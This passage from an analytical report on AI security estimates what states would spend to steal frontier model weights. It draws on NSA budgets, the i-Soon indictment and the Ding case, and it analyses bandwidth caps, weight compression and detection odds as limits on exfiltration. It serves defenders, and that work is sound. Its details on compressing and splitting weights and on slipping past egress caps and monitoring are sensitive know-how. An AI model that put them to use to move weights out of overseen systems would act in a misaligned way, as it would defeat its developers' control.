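A government with no hacking agency that wanted to rob a single company would need $60.3 million. An auditor who wanted to know whether the agency was worth its budget would look at the average. But if the agency already has the tools and is deciding whether to add an AI company to its targets, it only has to ask whether the weights are worth $0.3 million to it. Making the tools half as expensive again doesn't affect that decision. (Logjam's reusable first stage had the same effect.)

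The best public evidence on what a state spends is a secret US intelligence budget for 2013, which the contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists. Gellman and Nakashima (2013) reported in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* that the National Security Agency (NSA) set aside $25.1 million that year to buy software flaws. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that this would have paid for 100 to 600 exploits at the prices of the time, $40,000 to $250,000 each.

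The NSA could use those exploits many times. The same budget gave $651.7 million to GENIE, a project that hides programs called implants in foreign computers, routers and firewalls so the agency can control them remotely. GENIE placed implants on tens of thousands of machines a year. If it placed 20,000 and every one depended on a purchased flaw, which is unlikely, the purchases cost about $1,250 per machine. A year earlier, a single iPhone exploit had sold for $250,000.

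This is only a rough average, and it leaves out whatever the NSA spent on finding flaws itself. (Gellman and Nakashima wrote that the agency designs most of its own *implants*, which it installs after getting in, not that it develops most of the flaws it uses, as Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* took their report to mean.) So outsiders don't know the full or marginal cost of an NSA break-in.

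A state may steal exploits instead of buying them. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier reasons that if the NSA has broken into the networks of companies that sell exploits, Russia and China have presumably done so too. This is an assumption, and he has no evidence of a particular theft, but the Williams case shows that sellers do lose exploits.

The $10,000 to $75,000 that i-Soon charged for an email inbox comes closer to a marginal cost. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of ten people connected with the company, at least 43 bureaus of two Chinese ministries were customers, so the same staff and software served many buyers, and a bureau could order a single inbox without building anything.

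The price overstates i-Soon's own marginal cost, since it presumably had to cover wages, tools and failed attempts as well as profit. In one case, prosecutors say, i-Soon staff broke into the email server of a US religious organization and gained access to about 200 addresses. At the lowest price, 200 inboxes would have brought in $2 million, although after the first few, each one presumably took little extra work. The prosecutors don't say what anyone paid for the inboxes, and no court has tested these claims.

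Reuse isn't free, however. Each time an agency uses a tool, the target may notice and expose it, a risk that RAND acknowledges. Let *m* be the direct cost of attacking one more target, *F* the cost of replacing the tools and *d* the chance that an attack exposes them. In the long run, one more target costs

*m* + *dF*

In the example, a 1% chance of exposure adds $0.6 million to the marginal cost of $0.3 million, for a total of $0.9 million. That equals the average cost per target over 100 targets, because tools with a 1% risk of exposure last for 100 attacks on average. The marginal cost now depends on the price of the tools, and rises to $1.2 million if they cost $90 million. If the chance of exposure is only 0.01%, it adds $6,000 and RAND's warning holds almost in full. The warning also holds almost in full if an exposed attack costs the agency only one exploit out of a large stock, since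 a 1% chance of losing a $2 million exploit adds $20,000.

Some tools, however, work on only one target. According to RAND, the most capable states have teams that can tailor their research to a particular organization. If defeating equipment that only one AI company uses costs $20 million (an invented figure), the whole amount is part of the marginal cost of attacking that company. An unusual defence can therefore raise the marginal cost where a patch to a common browser may not. But it can also make the company less secure. RAND advises companies with modest security budgets to rely on existing products, because their own inventions are more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them.

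### Paths missing from the list

For more than half a century, governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. Miller revealed in *The CIA Secretly Bought a Company That Sold Encryption Devices* that the CIA secretly owned the company and could read the messages. Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries and made millions of dollars from it. The cheapest attack was through the supplier, and the victims paid for the equipment that made it possible. A customer who estimated the cost of an attack by counting possible keys or guessing the price of bribing a cipher clerk would have missed it.

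The Intercept's *Core Secrets* describes other secrets the NSA guarded especially closely. The agency worked with American and foreign companies to weaken their encryption, and it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on technology to defeat commercial encryption. Its secrets also included "close access" operations, which require someone to get physically near the target.

Defenders know that attackers compromise suppliers and gain physical access, and RAND's list of attack routes has categories for both. But they don't know the particular path, such as which supplier the attacker controls. An analyst can therefore write "compromised supplier" in an attack tree but can't sensibly estimate its cost. The price of the equipment doesn't indicate the cost of the attack. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device, but the attacker still has to get someone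 to plug it in.

RAND also assumes that states have methods no outside expert knows about. Flaws in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt connections, give a rough idea of how many. In the nine years after its developers began grading flaws by severity, people reported 21 high-severity ones, or about 2.3 a year. If an agency had found all of them two years before anyone else, it would have had about five unreported flaws at any time (2.3 × 2). If it had found one in five that early, it would have had about one. The shares and the two-year lead are guesses, but even the lower result means an up-to-date copy of OpenSSL would usually have had a serious flaw the agency could use.

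Secrecy makes it hard to correct such guesses. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The publicly known attacks are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a state carries out 800 ordinary break-ins and 200 attacks through suppliers, and that victims discover and disclose 20% of the break-ins and 2% of the supplier attacks. The public record would then contain 160 break-ins and four supplier attacks. An analyst using that record would conclude that about 2% of the state's attacks go through suppliers, when the true share is 20%.

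Without a good public record, experts have to rely on their own experience, which varies. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what attackers up to OC3 can do, but they agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. They also gave similar answers about purely digital methods, such as stolen passwords, but very different ones about physical access, suppliers and recruited insiders.

The experts' views on defence varied even more. Some thought SL3 protection was enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

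An average conceals this kind of disagreement. If half the experts give a route a score of 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if they all thought it had about an even chance of success. Averaging cost estimates can be even more misleading. Suppose half the experts believe a theft would cost $10 million and half believe it would cost $1 billion (invented figures). The average is $505 million, so a company might conclude that a state with $100 million to spend can't afford the theft, even though half the experts believe the state could pay for it ten times over.

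Secrecy hides failures too, so the public record doesn't necessarily make states look weaker than they are. According to the i-Soon indictment, company staff sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 2017, without success. The next year, a former employee tried about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency and also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity besides a password. The public learned of both attempts years later, from criminal charges. If most such failures stay secret, people may come to believe that state hackers always succeed.

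An unknown method may also have taken years of expensive research, and an agency that has only one or two may save them for targets it can't reach any other way. That would help an ordinary company, but it wouldn't reassure a company with one of the world's best AI models, since an agency might save them for that kind of target.

### People inside the company

In the invented attack tree, bribing an administrator cost $150,000. Real cases rarely provide such a figure, and the case most relevant to AI companies may not have involved a bribe.

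According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models, though he didn't take any model's weights. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

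In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as finding too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government at the time of the thefts. The trade-secret convictions remain, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

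On this account, no government paid Ding to steal anything. He hoped to get rich by starting a company. He applied to a Chinese government "talent plan", a programme to attract skilled people to the country, only in late 2023, after he had copied the files. Such a programme has mostly fixed costs and doesn't pay a set amount for each theft. Ji Wang, a fibre-laser expert in New York State, also wanted to start a business in China with research he had stolen from his employer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. In his case the jury did convict him of espionage.

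Other insiders act out of conviction. Gellman and Nakashima could report the NSA's budget only because Snowden had taken the documents and given them to journalists for free. Williams received $1.3 million for the exploit components he stole. An average of these cases wouldn't predict what the next insider will want.

An agency can also place its own employee in a company. According to The Intercept, the NSA has used secret operatives to penetrate companies. This probably takes the agency more time than money, since it has to find a suitable person, get that person hired and wait until the job provides the right access, while the company pays the salary. The cost of coercion is even harder to estimate. A government can threaten an employee, or the employee's relatives if they live within its reach, and the consequences for the government depend mainly on who finds out. RAND warns that companies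 will have a much harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations.

An attacker may not need to recruit anyone to obtain know-how, because an employee can unintentionally reveal a useful technique in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

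None of this makes recruitment easy for a stranger. Suppose a recruiter approaches a large company's employees one after another, without knowing anything about them. Each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 30% chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet (invented figures). The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.30) = 3.2%

Offering more money might raise the 1% a little, but a very large offer might also alarm more people. The recruiter's main problem is finding the right person, which is why a volunteer like Ding is much more dangerous than a random employee.

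A company can make recruitment harder without knowing anyone's price by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and requiring two of them to act together. The table assumes that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help a thief.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
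| 500 | 99% | 96% |

With 20 people, requiring two to act together cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten. With 500 it hardly helps, because there are almost certainly two willing people, although they would have to find each other or the attacker would have to find both. These results depend heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented, but the advantage of a small group doesn't depend on what a bribe costs. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights can't be safe unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the lost productivity.

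### Limits that money doesn't remove

In 2011 the NSA's GENIE program had active implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, or 12%, because, according to Gellman and Nakashima, people had to operate the machines by remote control. GENIE had a staff of 1,870, or one for every four or five machines in full use. The NSA had already broken into the other roughly 60,000 machines, so neither exploits nor access was the problem.

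The shortage raises the apparent cost of a break-in. Dividing GENIE's 2013 budget by the 85,000 implants it expected to have by the end of that year gives about $7,700 each. If the NSA could still make full use of only 12% of them, it spent about $63,000 per fully exploited machine. By then the agency had introduced an automated system that could potentially manage millions of implants, and AI could ease the shortage further by making attacks cheaper, so an estimate from 2013 may overstate the limit today.

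RAND reports that in 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and another $2.6 billion to training, which suggests that skilled people were still scarce. China may have less of a shortage. A former director of the FBI implied in 2023 that it had more than 175,000 hackers, though he did not say how many could carry out the most difficult operations.

Counting only wages understates the cost of an attack when skilled attackers are scarce. Suppose an agency has 40 specialists in five teams of eight, and each operation occupies a team for six months (invented figures). The agency can carry out ten operations a year. At $200,000 a year per person, the wages for one operation are $800,000. If an AI company's defences make an attack last a year instead, the wages rise by $800,000, which a rich state would hardly notice. But the team can't start its next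 operation in the meantime. If that operation would have been worth $50 million, the delay costs the agency about $50 million. An outsider can calculate the wages but can't know what else the team would have done.

Agencies can partly ease the shortage by paying contractors. The i-Soon indictment describes a company that sold hacking software to government bureaus and trained police officers to hack by themselves, so a bureau with no specialists could still pay to have an inbox hacked. For routine work like this, a price in dollars is a fair measure. It is less useful for an attack on a well-protected AI company, because the few people who could carry it out may not be for hire.

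The need for political approval can also limit how many operations a state carries out, whatever its budget. In October 2012 the US president issued a directive requiring his approval for military operations that would disrupt, destroy or manipulate computers. The directive largely exempted the intelligence agencies, so it would have restrained theft less than sabotage.

An agency whose methods are exposed can lose much more than one operation. In August 2016, someone published a collection of the NSA's hacking tools. *NSA's use of software flaws to hack foreign targets* (Nakashima and Peterson, 2016) cites experts who said the agency lost an offensive advantage. Anyone could study the tools and defend against them, which threatened every operation that relied on them. An agency with a valuable method may therefore decline to use it on a well-monitored target, even if the operation would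 be cheap.

Retaliation has had less visible effect. In October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding's own sentence of one day short of 12 months in prison, reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each trade-secret count. i-Soon's staff knew that their work could lead to US sanctions and criminal charges, according to the indictment, and did it anyway. Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025) notes that China is unlikely to extradite the people charged.

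In all of these cases the punishment fell on individuals or companies. Schechter and Smith's formula subtracts the expected punishment from what a thief gains, but when a state uses an insider or a contractor, the insider or contractor bears most of that punishment. The state pays for the risk only if they foresee it and ask for compensation. Ding was apparently working for himself, so he couldn't have asked a state to compensate him.

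A government may fear a serious crisis much more than criminal charges, and here too a single dollar figure is misleading. An operation certain to use up a $10 million exploit has an expected loss of $10 million, and so does one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a crisis that does $10 billion of damage. Many governments would approve the first and refuse the second, but a defender who knew only the expected loss couldn't distinguish them.

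### The case for raising costs anyway

Raising attacker cost still helps defenders even when estimates of that cost are unreliable. States have limited budgets and staff, so they must choose among targets. After spending $60 million on tools, the agency in the first example had $30 million left, enough to attack 100 targets at $0.3 million each. If better defences everywhere raise the marginal cost to $1.5 million, the same $30 million pays for only 20 targets, and 80 organizations escape attack even though the agency could have afforded to attack any one of them.

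The agency will presumably give up the least valuable targets first, which helps most organizations but not a leading AI company. If the agency values a model's weights at $500 million, the company remains a target whether an attack costs $0.3 million or $1.5 million. To deter the agency, the company would have to raise the cost of an attack close to $500 million or make the attack require so many scarce specialists that the agency would prefer to use them elsewhere.

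Some evidence suggests that states ration their effort. Nearly three quarters of the 231 offensive operations that US intelligence services carried out in 2011 were against top-priority targets. If operations required no money or staff and carried no risk, one would expect many more against unimportant targets. But US agencies define offensive operations as those meant to manipulate or damage data and computers, and they count the theft of information separately, so the figure doesn't show how carefully they choose whom to spy on.

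The number of GENIE's implants grew from 21,252 in 2008 to a planned 85,000 in 2013. This is consistent with the idea that an agency attacks more machines when each attack becomes cheaper, and should therefore attack fewer when each becomes more expensive. A larger budget could also explain the growth, and Gellman and Nakashima give no spending figures for the earlier years.

In the i-Soon indictment, a routine precaution helped to stop the attempt on the Department of Commerce's trade agency. But i-Soon staff broke into the religious organization's server before 2022 and again in 2022 or 2023, so any improvements the organization made to its defences in between did not deter them.

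To find out whether higher costs reduce the number of attacks, researchers would need to compare organizations that adopted a strong defence with similar ones that didn't, and count attempts as well as successful break-ins. Suppose each group has 100 organizations and initially faces 50 attempts a year in total (invented figures). If attempts fall to 20 in the protected group and stay at 50 in the other, the defence has reduced the total. If attempts fall to 20 in the protected group but rise to 80 in the other, the total is unchanged and the attackers have only switched targets. A company with the defence might be satisfied with either result, but a government that wants to protect the whole industry would need the first.

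Fewer detected attempts could also mean that attackers have become better at hiding, so researchers would need some evidence from the attackers' side. Several years of orders from a contractor such as i-Soon would help. If i-Soon charged more for inboxes with stronger protection and its customers ordered fewer of them, that would show that cost matters to the buyers. If they paid the higher price and ordered just as many, the defence would have raised the cost of spying without reducing the amount of it. A record of targets that an agency considered and rejected would be better still, especially if it gave the reasons, but such records usually become public only when someone leaks them.

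## Calculating minimum attack times and success rates by budget

A defender who can't estimate what a state would spend to steal a model's weights can still calculate the minimum time needed to transfer them out. RAND assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, while a password takes up a few bytes. If the weights can leave only over a link with a known maximum speed, the minimum time is their size divided by that speed, and a bigger budget doesn't make the link faster.

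Suppose the weights take up *S* bits, the thief can compress them by a factor *k*, and the link carries at most *R* bits a second. Sending them takes at least

*S* / (*kR*)

seconds. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, an uncompressed copy takes about 44 hours, so a thief could start on Friday evening and finish on Sunday. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 185 days. Fourfold compression cuts that to about 46 days.

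This is a lower bound on time, and it applies even to attacks nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on how the thief reached the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the reasoning: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

After a break-in, a company can use the same arithmetic to calculate the most data the intruder could have taken. A link of 1 megabit a second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, so an intruder who has been inside for 30 days could have taken at most 324 gigabytes. That is 16% of an uncompressed copy of the weights, or 65% of a copy compressed fourfold.

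The compression factor is the weak part of the calculation, because nobody has proved how small a useful copy can be. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports sixteenfold compression of a small open model with little loss of quality, and suggests that up to a hundredfold may be possible. Hundredfold compression would reduce the 185 days to 44 hours. The speed of the link is a physical limit, but because the bound also depends on the compression factor, it is closer to what Shannon called "a lower bound of sorts".

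### Fitting a service through the cap

A company can lengthen the minimum attack time by capping its outbound bandwidth, but the cap must leave room for the data it has to send out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that serve AI models. A company that sends out 300 gigabytes a day needs a link of about 28 megabits a second, which could carry 2 terabytes in less than a week. To stay under a cap of 1 megabit a second, it would have to shrink its output 28-fold.

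Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that much of this data can stay inside the data centre, including prompts, which users already have, draft answers, and most of a model's intermediate reasoning. The rest is mostly text, which compresses well. Rinberg and Carrell's group used a language model adapted to the subject of the conversation to compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. If a company used this saving to lower its cap from 1 megabit a second to 0.1, the minimum time for an uncompressed copy would rise from 185 days to about five years.

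In the most extreme method, a small model outside the protected area asks ten yes-or-no questions of a large model inside it, so only ten bits leave the area for each final answer. On harder tests, this closed between 7% and 38% of the gap between the two models. However, the small model did nearly as well, and on one test better, when it answered its own questions. The ten bits therefore carried little of the large model's knowledge, and a company that relied on this method would be selling a product much closer to the small model.

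### When the minimum time holds

The cap has to hold even if the thief controls the servers behind it. The attackers who matter here can probably change a limit set in software, but they can't change the settings of a link to make it exceed 1 megabit a second if it is physically incapable of going faster.

The cap must also apply to the total data leaving through all exits. Rinberg and Karvonen's group give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own link of 1 megabit a second, together they could send 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. People can also carry data out, and a technician who takes ten minutes to carry a full 2-terabyte drive to the car park moves data at 27 gigabits a second. Redwood Research therefore suggests a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and several independent devices counting the data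 on each outgoing cable. Some of these devices would be made by different manufacturing processes in case one has a hidden flaw. The count must include data that an attacker could encode in the timing of messages.

Finally, someone has to notice the theft and stop it before it is complete. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft goes unnoticed for *T* days as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection each day. The table applies this formula to a theft of 2 terabytes with transfers capped at 1 megabit a second, using two invented detection rates.

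| Compression | Minimum time | Unnoticed at 1% a day | Unnoticed at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 4-fold | 46 days | 63% | 9% |
| 16-fold | 12 days | 89% | 55% |
| 100-fold | 44 hours | 98% | 91% |

In the formula, each day is a new chance to catch the thief. But if the monitoring can't detect the thief's method at all, it will still miss it on day 185, so the long wait doesn't help the defender. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI data centres, and that the cost of idle computers complicates any decision to shut systems down.

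With a low enough cap, detection matters less, because the model goes out of date before the thief has all of it. If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, a model that cost $800 million to train would cost about $470 million to match after 185 days, so it would still be well worth stealing. A cap of 0.1 megabits would stretch the theft to five years, by which time matching the model would cost about $4 million.

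None of this protects against someone who uses the model without taking it, such as an intruder who controls the servers and could run it there. A cap also does little against distillation. At 17 bits per uncompressed token, 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would pass through a link of 1 megabit a second in 28 minutes.

### Caps that companies use or plan

RAND lists "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" among the measures for SL4, the level meant to withstand most $10 million state operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with security staff from AI companies, goes further. It proposes keeping the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data that still works if every other defence fails. According to the section *Prevent Exfiltration*, the limit is useful only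 if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and each company would set its own limit.

Data too big for the link would travel on encrypted drives. This keeps the link slow but gives data another way to leave, so a company would have to count and guard the drives as carefully as it guards the link. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

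Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, along with its ASL-3 protections against sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls limit traffic leaving the systems that hold the model weights, and let the company block a flow that looks like theft. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before being detected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. The first version evidently didn't achieve this. The announcement doesn't include the speed of the links or the size of the weights, so outsiders can't calculate a minimum time for the theft.

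Companies can also check what they send. Rinberg, Karvonen and their colleagues propose using a separate, trusted server to rerun a model's answers and detect hidden data. In tests on a mid-sized open model, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. (They write the traffic as "1000Gb", but their result requires gigabytes, not gigabits.) The delay depends on nobody having tampered with the trusted server, so it is a less secure bound than the speed of a cable.

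### Success rates for two designs

No one can calculate a minimum for most steps of an attack. For those steps, a defender can replace the single figure for attacker cost with the probability of success at each of several budgets. The defender also needs to state the period the probability covers and the attacker's starting point. In the invented example below, the attacker has one year and begins with no access to the company.

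| Attacker's budget | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 10% |
| $10 million | 30% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 95% | 60% |

Design X might be a well-maintained network built from standard products, with several hundred employees who can access the weights. Criminals rarely get in, but a state can almost always recruit one of those employees. Design Y might give only 20 people access and cap outgoing data, but run on in-house software with flaws that a competent gang sometimes finds. X is better against an attacker with $1 million, while Y is better against one with $10 million or $1 billion.

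Reducing each design to one cost hides this. Suppose a company defines the cost of a break-in as the budget that gives an even chance of success. If the probabilities rise steadily with each tenfold increase in budget, that cost is about $41 million for X and $316 million for Y, so Y looks almost eight times as strong. If the company uses a 5% chance instead, the cost is about $1.3 million for X and less than $1 million for Y, so X looks stronger. As with ML-KEM-768 and AES-192, the ranking depends on a choice that isn't visible in the final number.

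A company can still choose between the designs if it knows who is likely to attack. Suppose it faces *n* attacks with $1 million for every attack with $1 billion, and considers every theft equally harmful. X then suffers fewer thefts if

0.02*n* + 0.95 < 0.10*n* + 0.60

which means *n* must be at least 5. A company that thinks theft by a state would be far worse than theft by a gang would need a much higher *n* before it preferred X.

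The period matters because the chance of a successful attack accumulates over time. A 10% chance each year comes to 41% over five years if the years are independent. Repeated attempts also raise the total. If five states each spend $10 million on an independent attack against Y, and each attack has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Starting access matters even more. An employee who can already copy the weights may need no budget, so insiders need a separate table.

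The cap can supply part of Y's figure at $1 billion. Suppose experts give such an attacker a 50% chance of finding an exit that the cap doesn't cover. If there is none, they give it a 20% chance of sending the weights over the capped link unnoticed. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

Even a cap that made the link unusable would only lower this to 50%. The company would gain more by looking for other exits, but it couldn't have learned that from the 60% alone.

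### Where the probabilities come from

Tests are the most direct source, but they quickly become expensive. If ten red teams with $1 million each all fail to break into X, and the tests are independent, the company can be 95% confident only that such a team's chance of success is below 26%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is no more than 2% would take 149 failures in a row and cost $149 million. Ten tests at $1 billion each would cost $10 billion and take years. No private company could hire the people or borrow the secret tools that a state would use.

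Incidents at similar companies cost less to study. Four thefts in 200 company-years suggest a rate of 2% a year. But to turn this into a success rate, an analyst has to know how many attackers tried and what they spent, and victims rarely know either. Incident records also lag behind the attacks. RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a company counted as safe in 2026 may learn in 2029 that it had already been breached.

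Operations with $1 billion budgets are rare and secret, so a company has almost none to count and has to rely on expert judgement. RAND's experts agreed least at this budget level.

A company should ask all the experts about the same attacker, time period and starting access, and get a range and a best guess from each before they see one another's answers. It can then have them explain their disagreements and answer again. Including some questions with known answers shows whose ranges are usually too narrow. RAND showed its experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, which saves time but may pull their answers toward those scores.

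The ADVISE model of LeMay and colleagues combines judgements about individual attack steps in a simulation, which can calculate the probability of a break-in within a set period. Each step has a random duration and outcome, and the simulated attacker plans a chosen number of steps ahead or does nothing if no attack seems worthwhile. An analyst could run the simulation separately for each budget, giving the attacker the skills and access that the money would buy. With 10,000 runs, a result of 30% has a sampling error of only about one percentage point, but the experts' inputs may be off by thirty points.

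### Ranges and dates

An estimate should show which parts rest on evidence. For Y, a company might publish this (again invented):

| Budget | Best estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 5–20% | Tests and incidents |
| $10 million | 20% | 8–45% | Two tests and expert judgement |
| $1 billion | 60% | 15–95% | Expert judgement only |

If the range for X is 1–4% at $1 million, X is clearly better against small attackers. If X's range is 60–99% at $1 billion, it overlaps with Y's, and the best estimates alone don't show which design is better against a state. The overlap may arise because experts disagree about how capable states are, rather than about the designs. Asking each expert to compare X and Y directly can therefore help. If they all put Y's risk lower than X's, the ranking is fairly reliable even though nobody knows either number.

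Redwood Research's 2024 proposal for upload limits includes its author's personal estimates. He sees about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply ensure that nobody takes the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without a guarantee. He says he isn't a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject and hadn't had the post reviewed by specialists. There is no agreed test for "useful", so it would be hard to say later whether the 60% was reasonable.

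The estimate also needs a date and preferably a list of events that would make the company redo it, such as the release of a much better hacking model or a new connection to the building. A success rate for $1 million attackers calculated in February 2026 could have been badly out of date by April, after the tenfold jump in exploit-writing described earlier. The 185 days would have changed only if someone had found a better way to compress the weights.
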